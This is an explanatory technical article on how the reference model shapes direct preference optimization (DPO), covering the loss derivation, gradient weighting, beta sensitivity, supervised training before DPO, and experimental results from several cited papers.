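# Choosing the reference model for direct preference optimization

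## What the reference model does in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model judged to be better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and measures that change against a second language model whose weights stay fixed, called the reference model or reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it soon became a common step in training open models. The reference model usually gets little attention, since most people use a copy of the model they are about to train. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies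 in Direct Preference Optimization*, called DPO's dependence on the reference model important but under-explored.

DPO comes late in a model's training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues text and may not answer a question, so developers usually follow with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. The result is a supervised model. Developers then do preference training on pairs of responses, each containing a chosen response (the better one) and a rejected response.

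The probability a model gives to a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so for a response of a few hundred tokens it can easily be -100 or lower, and it can differ by tens between two responses to the same prompt.

### From a penalty to a loss

RLHF has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores a response y to a prompt x, to the preference pairs. Then they train the language model, written π, to produce responses with high reward while staying near the reference:

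$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. The coefficient beta sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

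This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by beta and changing the sign turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward term can then move inside the logarithm, which gives the expression the form of another KL divergence, this time between π and the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

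with a leftover term, −log Z(x), that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum. It is the reference model reweighted: every response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

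Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every string the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. For any language model and reference model, it is beta times the log of the response's probability under the language model divided by its probability under the reference.

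The last ingredient is a model of how comparisons come about. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator picks response y_w over y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference of two rewards enters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains involves two models whose probabilities anyone can compute. Putting the model under training, π_θ, in the place of π* and maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices gives the DPO loss:

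$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)\big],\qquad u_i=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big)$$

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and u_w and u_l are their implicit rewards. The four log-probabilities can also go together by model instead of by response, which makes the reference's part easier to see. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, define the policy margin as the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the model being trained, and the reference margin as the same difference under the reference:

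$$\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]$$

The code in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix also subtracts in this order. The difference Δ_θ − Δ_ref is the relative margin, the quantity that DPO increases.

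The reference model stays fixed during training and affects the loss only through Δ_ref, a single constant for each pair. Replacing one reference model with another therefore changes only these constants in the loss.

The loss also depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. It can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. This happens in practice. Liu and colleagues found that DPO generally lowered token probabilities, and that a small share of tokens accounted for most of the large changes.

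### The same reward with two references

To see how much the constants matter, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards r of 0, 1 and 2, and that β is 1. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The optimal probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by these factors and rescaled to sum to 1.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
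| First reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum for the first reference | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Second reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Optimum for the second reference | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The two references lead to different targets even though the reward is the same. With the first reference, the ideal trained model gives most of its probability to the two better responses. With the second, it still produces the worst response about three times in four, and further training toward the same objective would not change that.

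The implicit rewards hide the difference. For the first reference they come to −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, for the second to −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80. Each step from A to B to C is worth exactly 1, as it should be, and the two lists differ only by a constant, which is the log Z(x) that cancels. Someone who looked only at the implicit rewards would conclude that both runs had learned the preferences perfectly. Yet under the second reference's optimum, A remains about twelve times as probable as C. If C is the chosen response and A the rejected one, the reference margin is −4.5, the policy margin at the optimum is −2.5, and the relative margin is the required 2. (A pair whose rejected response is the more probable one under the reference, as here, is a misranked pair.)

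Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference gives every response a probability above zero, for any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, some language model can express them through its implicit reward. The choice of reference therefore doesn't limit which preferences DPO can represent, but it changes which language model represents them, and so which model people use.

Beta also changes the target. Halving it to 0.5 in the toy case squares the factors, which moves the optimum for the second reference to about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. C's probability rises a lot, but A's is still the highest. With a low enough beta, the reward would outweigh any reference with nonzero probabilities, while a very high beta would keep the optimum close to the reference.

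### How the reference weights the pairs

The optimum describes where training would end with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Real runs often last for one to three passes over the data, and for those it helps to look at a single step. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). With z = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), and with Δ_ref constant, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\;\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\;\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$$

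The direction of the step, ∇Δ_θ, raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it depends only on the model being trained. The reference model appears only in the middle factor, a gradient weight between 0 and 1 that scales the step for each pair. The weight is large when the relative margin is negative, meaning the model has moved the wrong way on that pair compared with the reference, and it shrinks toward zero as the relative margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting essential. A simpler method that raised chosen and lowered rejected probabilities without it made the model degenerate.

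Training nearly always starts from the reference model, so the two models are identical at first. Δ_θ then equals Δ_ref for every pair, which makes the relative margin zero and the weight exactly σ(0) = 1/2. On the first step, a pair that the reference ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore gets the same weight as a pair it gets badly wrong. The weights differ only once training changes the model.

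Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) made this point in *Pre-DPO* and described the reference as a data weight adjuster. They consider the uniform start wasteful, citing work outside preference training in which weighting examples unequally improved learning. The weights do start out equal, but it is less clear that any loss in standard DPO comes from the first steps, since a different reference changes the weights for the whole run.

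When the reference is not the initial model, the weights differ across pairs from the start of training. With beta at 0.1, a pair's weight starts at σ(1), or 0.73, if the reference margin is 10 above the initial model's margin, and at 0.27 if it is 10 below. Training therefore starts with more weight on pairs where the reference separates chosen from rejected more strongly than the initial model does.

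The same formula explains how beta works in practice. At a beta of 0.1, the weight of a pair drops to 0.10 once the relative margin reaches about 22. At 0.01 the relative margin has to reach about 220. A low beta lets each pair go on pushing for much longer, and the model ends up farther from the reference. (The beta in front of the gradient matters less, because the optimizers in common use largely cancel an overall change of scale.)

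The reference model restrains the policy less in DPO than in the KL penalty from which the DPO loss was derived. A preference dataset usually records one verdict per pair, and for a single fixed verdict the loss keeps falling as the relative margin goes to infinity. The reference therefore slows the policy's movement but doesn't stop it. Liu and colleagues mention a known complaint that the KL term tends to have too little effect in DPO and that the model tends to overfit, which the shape of the loss helps explain.

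Their experiments also suggest how much beta matters. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and Zephyr and Tulu 2, two influential recipes from 2023, also used 0.1. Liu and colleagues took the supervised models from Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B, and Tulu 2, built on Llama 2 7B, used each as its own reference, and varied beta. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, the Mistral model scored 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 with a beta of 0.1 and 16.25 with 0.01, then dropped to 12.36 at 0.005. The Tulu model scored 8.50 before DPO, 9.38 at 0.1 and 10.46 at 0.02. At 0.01 it fell to 7.86, below its score before DPO, and at 0.005 it degenerated.

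So the best beta differed by a factor of two between two models of the same size on the same data, and the safe range was narrow. Beta multiplies the reference margin, so a reference with larger margins may well need a different beta. Comparing references at a single beta can therefore favor one for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

### Three roles that are easy to confuse

Besides the model it produces, a DPO run involves models in up to three roles, and one model can fill more than one of them. The initial model provides the starting weights for training. The reference model provides the constants Δ_ref. One or more data-generating models wrote the responses in the pairs.

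In the pipeline Rafailov and colleagues first described, a supervised model writes two responses to every prompt, people choose the one they prefer, and training starts from that same model, with a frozen copy as the reference. Only one of the paper's three experiments, on movie reviews, used the same model throughout. A fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, a sentiment classifier ranked them, and the same GPT-2 served as the starting model and the reference. For summaries of forum posts, the preference data came from an earlier project, which had sampled from a different but similarly trained supervised model. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of responses from an unknown large model. They had no supervised model to start from, so they made one by fine-tuning a base model on the preferred responses.

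The middle arrangement, in which the initial model and the reference model are the same and the data come from elsewhere, is standard practice. Liu and colleagues write that the reference is typically the supervised model that DPO is about to train, and Pan and colleagues say the two models are commonly initialized identically.

Software defaults reinforce the habit of using the starting model as the reference. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that LLaMA-Factory with the TRL library, a widely used open-source combination, uses a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO if the user names no reference. In that paper's runs, the reference was the supervised checkpoint when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, and the base model when DPO was applied directly to base Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who changes the starting model and no other setting therefore changes the reference too,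 and either change could explain a difference in the results.

One model still commonly fills all three roles when it can easily produce its own data. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, had its supervised model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and kept about 21,000 pairs in which the chosen attempt scored strictly higher. A frozen copy of the same supervised model was the reference.

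*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as response pairs generated by the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Pairs from other models are off-policy. Fully online methods generate new pairs during training and need a judge available throughout to label them. Generating one batch before DPO begins takes fewer resources. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) notes that reinforcement-learning researchers use "on-policy" more strictly, only for responses sampled from the current policy. A batch generated in advance stops meeting that standard after the first update.

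Whether on-policy data are better depends on the task. In the *SIMPLEMIX* experiments with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO by 5.72 points in mathematics and 7.02 in coding, but lost to it by 2.85 points in creative writing and 3.29 in personal recommendations.

*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination, instead calls a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some very small probability. The paper argues that DPO cannot learn from other responses, because as the reference probability of a chosen response goes to zero, its implicit reward goes to infinity and the gradient weight vanishes. This seems too strong. Ordinary language models give every string some positive probability. And if training starts at the reference, the ratio inside the implicit reward starts at one however improbable the response is, so an off-policy pair starts with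 a weight of one half, like any other pair. The argument is stronger when training starts from a different model that gives the chosen response a far higher probability than the reference does.

### The usual data and the usual judges

Much of the evidence about reference models comes from one dataset, UltraFeedback, and two benchmarks. To build UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public sources. Four models answered each instruction, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

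DPO needs pairs, so most experiments use a binarized version with about 64,000 of them. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. These data are off-policy for practically every model since trained on them, including the Mistral and Llama 3 models common in this research, which are not in the pool of 17 models. Some groups therefore keep the prompts and replace the responses. For their instruction-tuned models, Pan and colleagues sampled six responses per prompt from the model about to be trained and used a separate reward model to pick the best and the worst.

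AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Early versions heavily favored longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

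They corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The correction narrowed the swing to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

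Length still affects the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length given to one trained Llama 3 8B model, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent. By comparison, Pan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points on the same measure from their change of reference model.

Arena-Hard has fewer and harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries, grouped them by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. A judge model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Among 20 leading models of spring 2024, Arena-Hard's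 ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, and length-controlled AlpacaEval's had a correlation of 0.92. Dubois and colleagues found a higher correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.98, but they ranked a wider range of models.

Those correlations come from comparing quite different models. Two DPO runs that differ only in their reference are much more alike, and Li and colleagues name checkpoints from a single training run as a case in which models are hard to tell apart with benchmarks. The evaluation is also circular, which neither benchmark can correct, because GPT-4 judged which responses in UltraFeedback were better and a later GPT-4 judges whether a model trained on those judgments has improved. A higher win rate shows that the model's responses have moved closer to those GPT-4 rates highly, but it is weaker evidence that people would also consider them better.

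## Supervised training on the chosen responses before DPO

Developers who download a public preference dataset often have no access to the models that wrote the responses, so they can't use one of them as the reference, as the original DPO pipeline requires. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a substitute for this case. The developer fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses, leaves out the rejected ones, and uses the result as the reference:

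$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" uses this step only for its dialogue task, where Pythia 2.8B, a small open base model, was fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations before DPO. The other two tasks already had supervised models. The stated purpose of the extra step was to reduce the distribution shift between the model that produced the data and the reference model in the loss.

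The dialogue result was good. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally cheap method whose responses beat the chosen responses in the dataset. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. But the comparison included no DPO run that started from the untouched Pythia model, so it doesn't isolate what the supervised step contributed. (Skipping supervised training altogether is a separate choice, which the next section covers.)

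The fitted reference is also not quite a copy of the model that wrote the data, because it never sees the rejected responses. Suppose a model μ writes two responses independently and an annotator picks one as the Bradley–Terry model describes. For a given prompt, the chosen response is then y with probability

$$p_w(y)=2\,\mu(y)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

The sum is the chance that y beats a random response from the same model. It can't exceed 1, so no response is more than twice as common among the chosen responses as in μ's own output. Let μ be the first reference from the earlier three-response example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The three responses' shares of the chosen responses are then 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. If the reference is a model that fits those shares perfectly and beta is 1, the DPO optimum is 0.18, 0.38 and 0.44,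 compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 when μ itself is the reference. Supervised training on chosen responses is therefore a mild form of preference training, and DPO shifts the model further.

### Probability that goes to neither response

The distribution shift matters because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in each preference pair, so it can fall no matter which other responses gain probability. RLHF instead averages its KL penalty over responses sampled from the model being trained, so the penalty rises if the model drifts toward a response that is very unlikely under the reference, whether or not that response is in the data.

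Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrated the gap with a small counterexample. There are three possible responses. The reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The data hold one pair, in which the first response beats the second. With a and b as the trained model's probabilities for these two, the reference terms cancel and the loss is

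$$\mathcal{L}=\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever the model gives the rejected response a probability of 0 and the chosen response a positive probability. Suppose there is also a third response that does not appear in the preference data. A model that gives the chosen, rejected and third responses probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 minimizes the loss, but so does one with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which produces the third response 90% of the time. RLHF could not produce the second model, because the reference gives the third response zero probability, which makes the model's KL divergence from the reference infinite.

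The example still holds with a more realistic reference model that gives no response a probability of exactly zero. If the third response has a reference probability of 0.001 and the other two split the rest equally, the KL divergence is about 6.0 for the model that favors the third response and 0.7 for the one that always gives the first. The KL penalty still clearly distinguishes the two models, while the DPO loss is zero for both.

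Xu and colleagues also proved a general version. Any model that RLHF can reach, by fitting a reward model to the pairs and then maximizing its reward under the KL penalty, also minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF can't reach some minimizers of the DPO loss. The theorem describes which solutions exist, but the one that training finds depends partly on the starting point.

In a simple model, each response has one adjustable score, and its probability is the exponential of that score, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. A DPO step raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The table below gives the probabilities before and after both scores move by 1.

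| | Chosen | Rejected | Outside the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response improbable at the start | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After DPO | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| After supervised training on the chosen response | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After DPO from there | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

When the chosen response starts out improbable, most of the probability that the rejected response loses goes to the response outside the pair, because that response was already probable. If supervised training first raises the chosen response's probability to 0.30, the same DPO update shifts the lost probability to the chosen response instead. This is the best argument for supervised training before DPO, but it applies only when the chosen responses are improbable under the starting model.

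A neural network uses the same parameters to score every response, so training on one pair also changes the scores of responses outside it. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on preference pairs that covered only some combinations of eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of some responses absent from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for RLHF, kept the absent responses at low probabilities, even though its reward model had also assigned overly high rewards to some of them.

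### The safety experiments

Xu and colleagues then tested the recipe, or something close to it, on SafeRLHF, a real dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons in which annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. The researchers merged the two judgments into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

The experiment started with supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The resulting model was both the initial model and the reference for the first DPO run. For the second run, which restarted DPO from scratch, the reference was the Alpaca model fine-tuned further on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. These aren't exactly the chosen responses, since a pair can contain two safe responses or none.

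The table gives their main results. Both scores come from the SafeRLHF project's evaluation models, and helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the model the project released.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO with the Alpaca model as reference | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
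| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Without the extra supervised stage, DPO improved safety somewhat but made the model less helpful. Adding the stage raised the safety rate by 16.4 points and helpfulness by 2.57. Xu and colleagues credit the improvement to the smaller shift between the model and the preference data.

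The PPO results suggest a different explanation for at least part of DPO's improvement. The same supervised stage raised PPO's helpfulness by 2.78, slightly more than DPO's. PPO learns from responses sampled from the model being trained, so it has no fixed pairs that could be out of distribution. The gain in helpfulness may therefore come mostly from better examples to imitate, which would help any method. PPO's safety rate was already close to 100 percent, so the comparison doesn't show where DPO's safety gain came from.

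A separate comparison in the paper lists a supervised Llama 2 7B with a safety rate of 52.1 percent. This is probably the model trained on safe responses. If so, the supervised stage contributed about 10 points and DPO then added about 20, whereas DPO added only 14 points to the Alpaca model. This would mean that starting from the safer model also made DPO more effective, but the evidence is one run on one dataset.

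Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised helpfulness by another 4 points and safety by 9. The researchers also tried replacing the data. The model trained on safe responses wrote new responses, a learned reward model labeled them, and DPO ran on the new pairs. The safety rate was 86.7 percent after one round and 99.7 percent after two. The new pairs thus improved safety more than supervised training did, but helpfulness stayed near −3.

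Supervised training doesn't guarantee that DPO will work. Xu and colleagues built preference pairs from the correct and incorrect programs in CodeContest, a dataset of programming competition problems. Their supervised Code Llama 34B solved 15.2 percent of the test problems when it could try 1,000 programs per problem on the public tests and submit 10. After one epoch of DPO, it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless code. PPO reached 22.4 percent.

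### Chosen responses weaker than the model

The recipe makes sense only if the chosen responses are worth imitating. That was a reasonable assumption for Pythia 2.8B in 2023, but models have since improved much faster than the standard preference datasets. Most responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than a good 8B model from 2024.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied training on responses from models weaker than the one being trained. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100, which left Vicuna 33B (1091) as the strongest. They trained two models with higher ratings, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (1103) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (1176). Each model went through supervised training on the chosen responses in one run and DPO on the pairs in another. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks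 of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction-following.

| Model | Before training | Supervised on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The stronger model lost almost 8 points after supervised training on the chosen responses. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions about their form, it fell from 78.2 to 59.9. Yet DPO on pairs with the same chosen responses improved it slightly. The hypothesis in the title is that the difference in quality between the two responses, the delta, can be enough for preference training to work even when both are worse than what the model already produces.

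Geng and colleagues compared supervised training with DPO in a controlled experiment that defined quality as the number of bold section headers in an answer. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct produced 5.9 headers on average. After supervised training on answers with three headers, it produced 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headers beat one with two, it produced 81.1, and nearly every word had become a header. Reversing the pairs brought the number down to 1.1, while pairs with three headers on both sides left it close to the original model's, at 6.1. So DPO learned from the pairs whether to add or remove headers, and the change went far beyond any example in the data. This is useful if more of the quality is always better, but here it made the answers unreadable.

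They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The classifier has a parameter vector θ, the correct labels come from a vector θ*, and two teachers with vectors θ_c and θ_r label random inputs, θ_c more accurately. The student maximizes the log-probability of the better teacher's label minus that of the worse teacher's. On average, its update points along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

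Imitating the better teacher alone would pull the student toward that teacher's parameters, θ_c, which does harm if the student is already closer to the true parameters, θ*. The difference between the two teachers' parameters has a positive component along θ*, even if both teachers are weak. It also contains their errors, but for random teachers in many dimensions these are nearly unrelated to the student's errors, so training on the difference improves the student if it stops in time. Under this analysis, a student with 80 percent accuracy improves with at least 90 percent of teacher pairs that are 70 and 60 percent accurate, once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The proof uses a loss without a reference model and assumes the teachers' errors are random, whereas two language models from the same family make some of the same errors.

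The larger test used Tülu 3, an open recipe that starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Its original preference data came from a pool of strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the supervised model but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5B version, without using a judge. The supervised model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.0 with the original data and to 63.4 with the Qwen pairs. The 0.4-point difference means little because they chose the best of five random seeds for their final setup, following the Tülu 3 developers' practice. The average over six safety tests fell from 93.2 for the supervised model to 87.3 with the original data and 85.5 with the Qwen pairs.

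One experiment tested when the quality of the chosen responses matters, using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Supervised training helped only when the model that wrote the responses was stronger than the model being trained, and it helped more as the writing model got stronger. The best DPO run with chosen responses from the 3B model gained more than supervised training on responses from the 72B model. For DPO, improving the chosen responses made little further difference once they were about as good as those of the model being trained.

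DPO made the model worse when the chosen response came from the 72B model and the rejected one from the 32B or 14B model, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behavior, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own. Supervised training on the chosen responses seems most promising in this case, because they are better than the model's own responses and the model probably assigns them low probability.

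None of these experiments ran supervised training on the chosen responses and then DPO on the same pairs. They show that the supervised stage can damage a model. DPO might repair some of the damage, but it would start from the damaged model and also use it as the reference, so the loss would no longer measure departures from the better original model.

### How far delta learning generalizes

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from pairs that always come from the same two models. They took the prompts of an existing preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and generated new pairs in which the larger model's response was always the chosen one. DPO on the original data, which was built with many models and a judge, raised the supervised OLMo 2 1B by an average of 4.80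 points across four benchmarks. With the new pairs, the average change was −0.14 points. They also trained six models from other families on responses from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. About half got worse, and the others stayed level or gained far less than from the original data.

Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models leaves clues that have nothing to do with quality. If the larger model shows some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

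$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

If a feature appears in 80 percent of one model's responses and 30 percent of the other's, it can be used to tell them apart with 75 percent accuracy, and more data from the same two models won't lower that figure. DPO can then reduce its loss by learning the feature, much as it did with bold headers. Drawing responses from more models weakened this effect for most of the trained models, even without a judge.

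This contradicts what Geng and colleagues found with closely related models. They trained the 7B version of OLMo 2 on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and reached an average of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original OLMo 2 preference data. The papers differ in model size, generators, benchmarks and training settings, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear. Curci and colleagues' results challenge the claim that two models are enough to produce good pairs, but they don't make it any safer to imitate weak responses.

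Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, includes a reasoning model trained with delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised training on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the supervised model worse, and takes this as a sign that the model had little left to learn from imitation. Preference training that used the same traces as chosen responses, paired with much worse ones, improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks. Qwen3 32B is larger than the models that wrote many of the responses in earlier experiments, so chosen responses from a capable model don't by themselves make more supervised training worthwhile. The benefit also depends on how much the model being trained has already learned from similar examples.

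### Training on both responses

Supervised training on the chosen responses fits the reference model to maximize their average log-probability. If the fit is complete and DPO starts from this model, any change can only lower that average on the training data. A drop in the log-probability of chosen responses is therefore expected with this recipe and isn't by itself evidence of failure.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work concluding more broadly that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. The argument relies on the average log ratio between the trained model and the reference being the negative of a KL divergence, which holds when the responses are typical samples from the reference. If chosen responses are improbable under the reference, their likelihood can still rise.

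The harmful version of this decline is the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from almost all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the discovery of this effect to Ren and Sutherland and traces it to the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method in the same framework.

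After two responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so DPO pushes a rejected token's probability down without directly pushing a chosen token's up at the same position. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the last is the rejected one. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores (logits) to lower its log-probability changes the three probabilities to 0.65, 0.34 and 0.002. The rejected token loses less than 1 percentage point, while the middle token loses about 5 and the top token gains about 5. This happens because the step raises each of the other scores in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token's score rises most.

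In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. The toy case suggests why this could help, even though it teaches the model responses it should later avoid. If supervised training first raises the rejected token to 0.34 and shrinks the others in proportion, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.26 and 0.34. The same step then changes them to 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Both other tokens gain because the rejected token now has more probability to lose.

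Supervised training before DPO changes the initial model, and it also changes the reference if the developer copies the model after the supervised stage, as common software does by default. Training on both the chosen and rejected responses should raise both of their log-probabilities, so it should move the reference margin less than training on the chosen responses alone. It is also closer to the original idea of a reference that resembles the model that generated the data, since that model wrote the rejected responses too. The obvious risk is with weak data, because if imitating weak chosen responses lowers a model's score by 8 points, imitating the rejected ones as well is unlikely to lower it by less.

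A developer can also keep the model from before supervised training as the reference and start DPO from the trained one. DPO then gives less weight to pairs whose margin the training has already widened.

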